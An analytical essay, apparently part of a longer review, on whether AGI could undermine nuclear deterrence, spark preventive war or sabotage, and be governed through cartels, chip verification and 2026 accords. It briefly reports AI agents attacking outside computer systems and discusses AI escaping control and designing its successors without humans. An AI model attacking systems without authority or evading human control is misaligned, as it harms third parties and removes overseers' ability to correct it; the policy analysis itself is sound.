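In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that no lead in AI is likely to put a well-armed nuclear state at a rival's mercy. He means his argument to apply to today's AI, AGI and superintelligence. He thinks AGI would not make it much easier to take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed state, or to coerce one over something it cares about deeply, though he doesn't claim that AGI would leave war unchanged.

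### Why the stronger side can't simply invade

A nuclear missile can destroy a city without anyone first defeating the army that defends it. A state that is losing on the battlefield can therefore still devastate the winner, so the size of its forces and economy matters much less than it used to. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the United States' population and 2% of China's. Before nuclear weapons, it would have needed a great power's protection to survive a determined attack. Today it can deter an invasion alone, and an American advantage of thousands of warheads has not stopped North Korea's weapons programme.

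Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Kim Jong Un would probably accept more risk to stay in power than any American president would to remove him. AGI could make a country much richer and its drones much deadlier without changing which side would accept more risk. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay for Foreign Affairs, point out that the American economy is already almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington still struggles to get its way with either country.

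In the auction, the weaker side can protect only what it values most. Fearon accepts that the first state to exploit AGI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, and he mentions that China might try to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. On conflicts below the nuclear level, he is closer than his conclusion suggests to those who expect AGI to give a decisive advantage.

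### How close to perfect a disarming strike must be

An attacker would need either a near-perfect defence or a "splendid first strike" to escape nuclear retaliation. A splendid first strike destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them, so it would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker destroys each warhead with probability p, and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The chance that none of n warheads survives is

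p^n.

| Warheads | Chance that none survives if p = 99% | Chance that none survives if p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each warhead has only a 13% chance of destroying all 200. At 99.9% per warhead, the chance of destroying them all rises to 82%, which leaves almost a one-in-five chance that at least one survives. For a 99% chance of destroying them all, the attacker could fail no more than about once in 20,000 attempts.

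The attacker would also have to know the attack's failure rate in advance. Showing with 95% confidence that a method works 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Fearon considers real-world testing impossible, because the attack would happen once and depend on thousands of uncertain steps.

A navy can practise following a rival's submarines in peacetime, but it cannot rehearse destroying all of them at once. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was fairly good at following Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, when they were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Testing malware on a rival's real command network is dangerous, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of an attack.

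### When warheads share a weakness

Warheads don't really survive or fail independently. Those on the same submarine sink together. If a state keeps its 200 warheads on five submarines, and the attacker sinks each submarine with 99% probability, the chance that none survives is

0.99⁵ ≈ 95%,

instead of 13%.

A command system is a more serious shared weakness, because surviving warheads are useless to a government that can't order their launch. If c is the chance that the attacker silences the whole system for long enough, the chance of no retaliation is

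c + (1 − c) × p^n.

If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 warheads (p), and there is a 50% chance that a single failure stops every launch (c), the chance of no retaliation is about 57%. If p falls to 90%, about 20 warheads survive on average, but the chance of no retaliation is still 50%. The attacker's accuracy against each warhead therefore hardly matters when a single failure can stop every launch.

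Nuclear states have prepared for attacks on their command systems. 80,000 Hours' interview with Winter-Levy and his co-author, Nikita Lalwani, describes the "letter of last resort" on British submarines, which may tell the captain to retaliate if a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, Moscow had a system called Dead Hand that was designed to retaliate automatically if the leadership was gone. Some command bunkers lie at least 700 metres underground. Fearon adds that disabling communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications were restored. These precautions lower c, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

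The attacker can have shared weaknesses too. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a flaw in its targeting software makes every attack fail, and that otherwise every attack succeeds. Each of the 200 warheads still has a 99% chance of being destroyed, and two survive on average, as they would if the attacks were independent. But the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying all 200 and a 1% chance of destroying none. A leader might find that gamble tempting, though testing could easily miss a flaw that appears only in a full-scale attack.

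### Cheap ways to stay hidden

A threatened state would try to stop the attacker from reaching 99%, and it would not need advanced AI to do so. Winter-Levy and Lalwani suggest putting nets over roads, building decoy launchers, sending fewer radio signals and driving launchers faster. On open ground, the area where a launcher could be grows with the square of its speed, so driving 40% faster roughly doubles the area to search. At sea, a navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines in guarded waters near home.

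Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, doubts on more technical grounds that AI could find everything. According to Fearon, Geist argues from theoretical computer science that the necessary "sensor fusion", or combining readings from many instruments into one picture, may be beyond any computer. If three sensors each detect the same 20 objects, for example, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match their readings, and no known method quickly finds the best match in every case. Decoys increase the number of possible matches by adding more objects.

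Such limits are less decisive than they sound, because a computer might still find a good answer in most real cases. Winter-Levy was not sure he would go as far as Geist. But success in most cases may not be enough for an attacker that must find every submarine.

Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. His 2023 book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes "fog-of-war machines" that would use AI to deceive an enemy about what is happening. Karadeniz (2025), in a review also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, considers them one of the book's most inventive ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues count such a machine among the possible superweapons of a dominant state, but Geist thinks it could help deterrence hold, as Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* explains. Deception probably helps the defender more, because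 an attacker has to be right about all of a state's hidden submarines, so the state needs only to create doubt about one.

Missile defence faces similar problems, since decoys often cost far less than the interceptors they waste. Winter-Levy said the United States might spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might also smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

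### An AGI that can do anything

Fearon objects to a style of argument he calls "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. In his example, if AGI could hack a nuclear command system, the defender could disconnect the system from outside networks, but then perhaps AGI could brainwash the officers who run it. Fearon has no answer to the brainwashing, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the world's five biggest problems if AGI could do that.

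If AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the possible threats are endless and there is no defence against them. The only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere at once. Racing to build AGI first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power.

He therefore looks for limits on what AI can predict. If a general picks a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, an AI can't predict the choice, at least until the order goes out, because it lacks the information it would need. For similar reasons, no AI could predict whether a particular war would turn nuclear. Better simulations might help, but nobody could check them against real nuclear wars.

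This is a good reply to people who rely on weapons that nobody can yet describe. It is less effective against Pimpale, who names the satellites, drones and interceptors he expects and explains how AI could make them cheaper. Fearon also gives the defender some of the freedom he denies the attacker. In two of his four exchanges, the defender has a response, but Fearon says little about how long either response would take to put in place.

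### How fast armed forces adopt technology

The tank illustrates Mitre's point that adopting a military technology matters more than inventing it. Britain first used tanks in 1916, but in 1940 Germany defeated France with fewer tanks than the Allies had, partly because it was better at coordinating them by radio and with aircraft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests a lead in AI is unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance.

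Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures, who often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, said that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process". He compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Another interviewee thought that leaders had enough information about AI but lacked a "visceral" belief in it. This testimony deserves weight because the interviewees have tried to change large organisations themselves, but it describes institutions in peacetime.

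Fearon explains more fully what slows adoption. Even if an AGI worked out how to make drone swarms fight brilliantly, people would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of details and turn the drones into a fighting force, and different parts of the organisation would want different things. Fearon compares this disagreement to mathematical limits on combining people's preferences into a single decision. The comparison is a stretch for an army, where a commander can overrule objections, but the factories and training would still take time. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, assumes that major militaries would need more than a few years after AGI arrives to integrate it widely.

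Armies adopt technology faster when they are losing people. Fearon himself notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russia. Some uses of AI also need little new equipment. An intelligence agency could run a better model on the satellite images it already has, while a new fleet of underwater drones would take years to build. Slow adoption is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a missile shield will appear suddenly, but a weaker reason to doubt a sudden improvement in hacking or in finding mobile launchers.

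Slow adoption can also hurt the defender. According to research that Winter-Levy described, the Soviet navy was slow to change its equipment and habits while the Americans were tracking its submarines.

### Small arsenals

Fearon's conclusion applies to states whose forces can survive an attack, and the forces of some nuclear states may not. North Korea, his main example of a weak state that nuclear weapons protect, is one of the more doubtful cases. As the table shows, an attacker with a 99% success rate against each warhead has an 82% chance of destroying all of a 20-warhead arsenal, compared with 13% for 200 warheads. The missile defence that Winter-Levy described could also worsen North Korea's position without changing Russia's.

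Deterrence depends on the number of hiding places as well as the number of warheads. Britain relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear deterrent, and usually has only one or two on patrol. An attacker that could track those and strike the rest in port would not have to find any mobile launchers. AGI might therefore leave deterrence between the largest nuclear powers intact while making it much less reliable for smaller ones.

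### The dangers of rearming

Measures that preserve deterrence can make nuclear war more likely. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect that a state worried about its missiles might build more warheads, give launch authority to the crews of mobile launchers and cut the number of steps needed to retaliate. Faster launchers are harder to hit but more likely to crash. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry most about states with less money and experience, such as India and Pakistan. Horowitz (2026) adds that states less confident in their ability to retaliate seem more likely to integrate AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed.

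Fearon acknowledges these dangers, and some of his countermeasures are alarming. A bomb hidden in a rival's port would restore the ability to retaliate, but it could go off without the warning a missile launch gives. Missiles programmed in advance and cut off from further communication would be hard to hack but also hard to call back. Deterrence could survive in the sense that no state could safely disarm another, while strategic stability got much worse.

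### A lead that outlasts the countermeasures

Winter-Levy considers the relative speed of two processes critical: how fast a leader turns AI progress into military advantage, and how fast its rivals adapt. If a rival takes n years to notice a breakthrough and r years to respond, and the leader needs a years to turn it into a usable attack, the period of danger lasts

n + r − a

years, or doesn't occur if the result is zero or less.

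Suppose the leader secretly uses AI to find mobile launchers in data it already collects. If the leader needs one year to prepare, and the rival takes two years to notice and another to respond, the rival is exposed for two years. If the leader instead needs five years to build a fleet of new satellites, and the rival notices after six months and responds in three years, the rival has responded before the fleet is ready. These numbers are invented, but Winter-Levy makes the same distinction between hidden improvements in intelligence and visible changes such as new missile defences.

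If AI progress were very fast, a rival might still be responding to one breakthrough when the next arrived. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that this could change their conclusion. Pimpale thinks leaders might also become more willing to attack, because more accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads. He estimates that this could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands.

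History gives some reason to doubt that a lead in AI would last. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Toby Ord's finding that Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. Ord expects that even with similar security, important AI ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years after 1945 but never used it to attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to leaders' doubts that the public would accept such an attack. But one case is weak evidence of what another government would do, especially if that government thought its lead was about to disappear.

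### What the two sides disagree about

Fearon and Pimpale agree that hidden weapons have made a disarming strike impractical so far, and that a threatened state would respond to better ways of finding them. They disagree about what that response would cost a state without comparable AI. Pimpale, who thinks it could become unaffordable, compares the AI leader's interceptors with its rival's missiles, and the leader's weapons with the rival's silos. Fearon and Winter-Levy emphasize decoys and other simple measures. If a decoy costs $50,000 and the leader must spend $500,000 to identify or destroy it, the defender would still spend less than the leader after a fivefold cut in the leader's costs, but not after a twentyfold cut.

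The other disagreement is political. Many academics think that once retaliation is possible, the number of surviving warheads hardly matters. But American policy has long given weight to "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. AI might keep losses near the lower figure even if it never makes a perfect strike possible. Deterrence would then depend on whether a president would risk two cities to win a war.

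Present evidence supports Fearon on the largest arsenals, because no state has shown that it can track all of a major rival's submarines and launchers at once. Past predictions are also a reason for some caution about claims that deterrence is about to end. Two leading scholars said in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and said so again in 2023, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. They could still be right, since a state can become vulnerable without being attacked. A sustained fall in the cost of telling real launchers from decoys would be better evidence of a shifting balance than higher AI test scores.

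## Whether the race to AGI could itself cause war, and what states could do

A government could start a war over AGI before anyone has built it. Its leaders would only have to believe that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, and they might believe this even if their own nuclear forces would still deter an attack.

### Why a near date is dangerous

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller considers preventive attack the most relevant path from an AGI race to war. A state that expects to be much weaker in a few years may prefer to act while it still can. Leaders who think a rival will reach AGI in 2050 can build up their own programme and keep the option of attacking later, but if they think it will happen in eighteen months, they will soon lose that option.

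Mueller lists ways to attack an AI programme without an invasion, including missile strikes on data centres, corrupted software and the assassination of researchers. A state that already had AGI might also attack, to stop anyone else from catching up.

The race would lead to war only if it gave leaders a reason to attack and deterrence failed. Mueller notes that most discussion of AI concentrates on the reason to attack and neglects deterrence, which usually works when the harm from war is obvious. Desperate states are an exception. He gives the example of Japan in 1941, and can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they expected a decisive defeat in the AGI race. But he also points out that China might be content to let American companies build AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use, in which case attacking the laboratories would destroy what its spies were trying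 to steal.

Past preventive strikes are only a partial guide. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but both leading AI powers do. Covert sabotage is therefore more likely than open bombing, because the attacker can hope to escape blame.

### Whether a fast race is safer than a slow one

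The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how far rivals have got. She builds on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which a state that can't tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive assumes the worst and arms itself, which alarms the rival. Between 1945 and 1962, such uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI progress is harder to observe than missiles, because it lies in code, data and private computing clusters.

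Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years and would prefer it sooner. She thinks it could calm crises because leaders could use it to simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and governments whose forecasts roughly agreed would be less likely to misread each other.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that speed is itself dangerous because companies in a hurry cut corners on safety. He reports that outside testers now get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do.

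Brundage expects armed forces to face the same pressure. If each side hands more decisions to machines for fear of being slower, the result could be a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate before people understand what is happening. The term comes from the stock market's flash crash of 2010. The Cold War rivals had years to develop the idea of mutual deterrence and to open lines of communication, but with AI the balance of power could change within weeks or months.

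A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a slow race lasts 20 years with a 2% chance of war each year. The chance of war over the whole period is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

A five-year race would be safer than one four times as long if the yearly chance of war rose to 5% (23% overall), but more dangerous if it rose to 10% (41% overall). Cutting the race to a quarter of the length helps only if the yearly risk grows less than about fourfold and the danger ends when AGI arrives. Brundage would dispute the second condition.

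Nobody can measure these yearly risks, but it is easier to judge a weakness in Kreps's argument, which assumes that governments and rival companies can observe test results, computing power and other signs of progress. The editors of the volume ask whether competitive pressure would make such openness less likely. It might, since Anthropic recently kept much of METR's evidence out of the published report, partly to avoid helping competitors. A fast, secret race would combine the dangers that Kreps and Brundage describe. Slowing down would not remove the uncertainty either, since each state could doubt that its rival had slowed.

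Brundage's forecasts have been too early. He predicted that AI would probably be superhuman at almost all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025, but by then the best score on FrontierMath was about 40%. His point about cutting corners doesn't depend on those dates, and it has more direct evidence behind it than the hope that AGI will help rivals understand each other.

### When striking first looks worthwhile

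Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares an AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a state gains from striking first only if success is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − p)D) / p.

p is the probability that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, I is the cost of the attack, and D is the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails. The formula sets the expected result of striking, pV − (1 − p)D − I, equal to zero, the value assigned to leaving things as they are.

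With I = 1 and D = 100, success must be worth 910 if the strike has a 10% chance of working, 102 if it has a 50% chance, and about 12 if it has a 90% chance. Fear of retaliation therefore restrains an attacker much less when the strike is likely to work.

The zero is harmless when both sides can live with the status quo, but a state that expects domination doesn't see waiting as free. Suppose its leaders think there is a probability q that the rival will soon dominate them, which would be a loss of M. If war would end the rival's bid either way, the threshold becomes

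V = (I + (1 − p)D − qM) / p.

If p = 50% and M = 60, success must be worth 90 to justify a strike when the leaders put the chance of domination at 10%, but only 6 when they put it at 80%, even though nobody's weapons have changed. This is why Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI. He advises a government that is ahead in the race not to oversell the technology's military potential, but admits that officials have little influence on perceptions of AGI compared with companies that want to attract investors.

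A state needs less fear to justify sabotage, because it risks less. If D is 5 instead of 100, Tan's original formula gives a threshold of 7 at p = 50%, even for a state with no fear of domination.

### Why shared ruin might not restrain a race

In a nuclear standoff, a larger D makes a first strike less attractive. Tan argues that this restraint disappears in an AGI race, because an AGI that escaped control would ruin both states, whichever of them had deployed it. In this part of the model, p is the chance that the AGI is safe, V is the value of controlling it, I is the cost of deploying it, and S is the share of V that goes to the state that comes second. The two states can expect

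first: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

second: SpV − (1 − p)D.

The expected cost of ruin, (1 − p)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares them. Going first is better than coming second whenever V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)p).

Tan assumes that S is close to zero, because the winner would dominate in every field. With I = 1 and D = 100 as before, the thresholds are:

| Chance that the AGI is safe (p) | Value at which deploying beats coming second | Value at which deploying has a positive expected result |
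|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 910 |
| 50% | 2 | 102 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 12 |

Tan calls the range between the two values the "suicide region". Suppose p is 50% and V is 50. A state that deploys first can expect 25 − 50 − 1 = −26, and one that comes second can expect −50. Each state prefers to deploy first, although both expect a loss. A larger D widens the region.

The comparison leaves out the outcome in which neither state deploys, which is worth zero to both and so is better than −26. Tan sets it aside because the model describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. That is a strong assumption. If a state thinks its rival will deploy with probability r, holding back is worth −50r, so deploying first is better only if r is above 26/50, or 52%. If ruin were ten times as bad, r would have to exceed 95%. The size of the catastrophe therefore does restrain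 a state that has some real doubt about what its rival will do.

The assumption that the second state gets nothing also looks doubtful. Rivals are likely to stay close behind through spying and their own research, and the largest nuclear arsenals would probably still protect their owners. In Tan's equation, giving the second state a modest share of the prize makes little difference. A quarter of the prize raises the first threshold in the 50% row only from 2 to 4. The second state would need about 49.5% of the prize for neither state to deploy earlier than would be best for the two together. But a share matters more when the rival's decision is uncertain. With a quarter of the prize guaranteed, a state would deploy only if it thought its rival was more than 74% likely to deploy, compared with 52% if the second state got nothing.

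Fear of domination works in the opposite direction. Tan gives a dominated state a payoff of zero, the same as for a state that keeps the status quo in the nuclear case. If domination instead meant a loss of 60, a state with no share of the prize would deploy once it thought its rival was more than about 33% likely to deploy. Evidence that a nuclear-armed state could safely come second would therefore make restraint easier, even if coming second still meant less wealth and influence.

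Other models leave more room for cooperation. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint if it could rely on the other. They add that a government racing because it thinks superintelligence would be decisive should expect its rival to think so too, and perhaps to consider war. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) also finds that shared risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

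In Tan's model, a larger catastrophe would speed up the race in one case, when each state believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Going first then seems to protect everyone. With D = 100 and a believed safety advantage of ten percentage points, this adds 10 to the value of going first. Tan therefore doubts that a serious but survivable AI disaster would persuade states to stop racing. But such a disaster might also lead governments to change the payoffs, for example by holding developers liable for unsafe deployment, and Tan accepts that this could work.

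### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to prepare attacks on rivals' AI projects regardless of what anyone recommends, and want to use these preparations as a deterrent. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each side threatens to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance. The sabotage could escalate from covertly interfering with training runs to destroying data centres.

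In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the threat is practical because the biggest data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most AI laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. Under their scheme, states must be able to see enough of each other's projects, discuss which activities would provoke an attack, and try milder measures before harsher ones. They should also avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that a rival sees it as a drastic escalation. The main activity to deter would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement.

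RAND researchers have criticised both the threat and the intelligence it would depend on. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that either would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, since no obvious threshold separates ordinary research from a bid for dominance. He writes that each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia".

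Even rare mistakes would add up. Suppose each state has a 2% chance every three months of wrongly concluding that its rival has crossed the line. Over ten years, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is

1 − 0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 80%.

Milder first steps would make an early mistake less costly, but they wouldn't make it less likely.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whose objections Hendrycks and Khoja discuss, also argue that a state has little reason to give in to a threat of sabotage, since it loses its project whether it gives in or the rival carries out the threat. If a project costs 1 and success is worth 20, a state that cares only about the expected result will go ahead unless it thinks sabotage is more than 95% likely to work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is still useful because it forces the racing state to spend money on protection and may steer it towards less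 risky methods. They also think a state would hesitate if it expected the attacks to get worse.

Some critics object that a victim of sabotage under MAIM might be unable to identify the saboteur or retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer this well, since MAIM works by disabling a project, not by retaliating for an attack. They are also right that secrecy and sudden breakthroughs would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are less convincing on where to draw the line, when they say that deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity, as it does for cyberattacks on power grids. The automation of AI research happens gradually and inside a company, so it is harder to see than a blackout. A foreign government would have to decide how much of a rival's research it would tolerate AI leading, and would depend on spies or the company's own figures to know when that limit had been reached.

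### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence, which was stable because neither side could gain by attacking first. He proposes instead that the United States and China first formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He doesn't expect promises alone to be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little. Under his proposal, each would also closely monitor AI progress, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its computing networks and essential services hard to disable.

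Two other RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), propose a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever course AI takes and to leave later leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it. The strategy is attractive when forecasters disagree by decades, since spare data centres and better defences against hackers are useful whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050.

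Protection is expensive, however, and a government has to pay for it in advance. Mueller points out in the Kreps volume that an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains, so partial protection may achieve little. The United States government also has limited influence over the private companies that own most of the country's AI industry. A company competing for customers may not want to pay for duplicate facilities or slow its researchers down with tighter security.

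Resilience also conflicts with MAIM, which needs data centres to remain vulnerable. If AGI can't give anyone a decisive advantage, protecting data centres is clearly better, because it removes the temptation to attack them. If AGI can give one, a rival that can no longer use sabotage may have to choose between submission and a wider war. Mazarr largely avoids this dilemma by assuming that superintelligence will emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment brings total dominance. The slow pace of military adoption supports his assumption, but the recent acceleration at Anthropic makes it risky to rely on gradual progress in the laboratories.

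### A cartel to separate military AI from civilian AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think states will not be able to control AI through a traditional arms treaty. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike and it is part of almost everything a modern state does. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's tanks or aircraft, but if they examined the country's AI models, they might learn about both its weapons and its companies' trade secrets.

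Vaynman and Volpe, in their essay for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, therefore propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would agree to make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, for example with special chips, separate networks or a digital watermark, but they would not limit AI itself. Vaynman and Volpe compare this with long-range rockets. In the 1960s, governments at first deployed missiles and space launchers in similar ways, but they later put missiles in hardened underground silos and kept space launchers above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

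Companies might join for commercial reasons. Governments could buy military AI only from members and help them pay for compliance. Vaynman and Volpe note that American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

A watermark identifies only the systems whose makers chose to include it, and a state planning a secret attack would leave it out. Cartel members could inspect each other for unmarked systems, but inspections would again risk exposing secrets. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states would cheat unless any secret lead was short and brought only a limited advantage. Those are close to the conditions under which AGI would not be decisive anyway. The cartel could help rivals manage ordinary military AI, such as drones and targeting software, but it offers little protection if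 AGI is decisive, which is the case governments fear most.

### Verifying an agreement through chips

Brundage is more hopeful about verification, because training the most advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Most of them come from a supply chain that includes Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An inspectorate like those for nuclear and chemical technology could track the chips and help check that states were following agreed safety and security rules.

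This seems to contradict Vaynman and Volpe, who write that AI lacks such choke points and cite the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek despite American export controls. Much of the conflict disappears if inspectors only have to estimate the largest training run a country could carry out. They can do that from a count of chips, even though they can't tell from it whether a model will fly drones or write advertisements. An agreement to limit the size of training runs needs only that estimate, at least at first.

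Better algorithms would gradually weaken such a limit. Suppose a state declares a million chips but hides another 20,000, and that a forbidden training run would take three months on the full million. The run would take 50 times as long, or 150 months, on the hidden chips alone. But if better algorithms cut the computing power needed by two-thirds each year, the same run started two years later would take about 17 months. Inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller hidden stocks, or the states would have to keep lowering the limit.

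States can also hide who is using a chip. Brundage cites a report that Chinese companies flew suitcases of hard drives abroad to get around American chip restrictions. An inspector who knows where a chip is may still not know what it is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest AI-assisted inspections of data centres and devices that verify a chip's location, though methods for both are at an early stage.

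Tan points out that verification could even cause a crisis near the end of a race. A state that confirms its rival is years from AGI has time for safety work, but if it confirms that the rival is weeks away, it may deploy an unsafe system of its own or attack. Tan would therefore combine inspections with an agreement to share the benefits of AGI. But if the winner had a decisive advantage, nobody could force it to share. The agreement would be more credible if both sides exchanged benefits before AGI arrived and stopped if either broke the rules.

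Despite these difficulties, the two governments share some interests. Neither gains if the other loses control of its AI, or if terrorists steal the most capable models. Brundage also notes that in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. That promise is hard to verify, but making it was in both sides' interest.

### What governments and companies have agreed so far

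In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents had attacked outside computer systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

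On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. In early October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo.

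The United States and China made a separate arrangement after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping. On 25 September, Washington announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

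An incident channel could help if one country's AI agents accidentally attacked the other's networks, because a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. It would do less to reassure a government that thought its rival was about to achieve AGI. The reported terms of the accord and the dialogue neither limit training runs nor let either state inspect the other's data centres.

Meanwhile, OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, and METR has reported faster progress at Anthropic. Outside evaluators can produce such findings only if companies give them access, and those findings may convince a rival government that it has less time than it thought.

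## Weapons expertise for small groups, and AI systems acting without authority

James Fearon doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power disarm another. He expects the worst effects on security to come from individuals and small groups, and argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that AGI would speed up "the democratization of WMDs and mass subversion". Unlike a government planning an attack, a few people with a hidden laboratory may have no territory or population to lose, and threats of retaliation won't restrain them if nobody can identify them.

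### Why a few people could matter so much

Fearon thinks it obvious that if AGI let anyone design, build and release a deadly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. Suppose one person in 10 million would do it if they could, or 800 people in total. If one person in 100,000 has the skill and the means, the expected number of people both willing and able is 800/100,000, or 0.008. If AI raises the share of capable people to one in 1,000, the expected number rises to 0.8. These figures are invented and assume that skill and malice are unrelated, but they show why an increase in the number of capable people could matter even if nobody's intentions changed.

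Fearon worries slightly less about states, because they fear retaliation in kind and would have to keep their own people from falling ill. He says terrorists have rarely managed such attacks partly because producing and delivering an agent on a large scale is difficult, and easier to detect than making it in the first place. A pathogen that spreads by itself would remove much of that obstacle.

Fearon uses "subversion" to mean influence campaigns that destroy trust in government and between citizens. He expects AGI to increase scepticism and division, and considers it fanciful that it could make huge majorities believe whatever its owner liked. He notes that social media already has this effect without much help from AI. His claim about subversion is therefore mostly that an existing trend would get worse, and it depends less on AGI than his claim about weapons does.

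### What a mentor adds to a search engine

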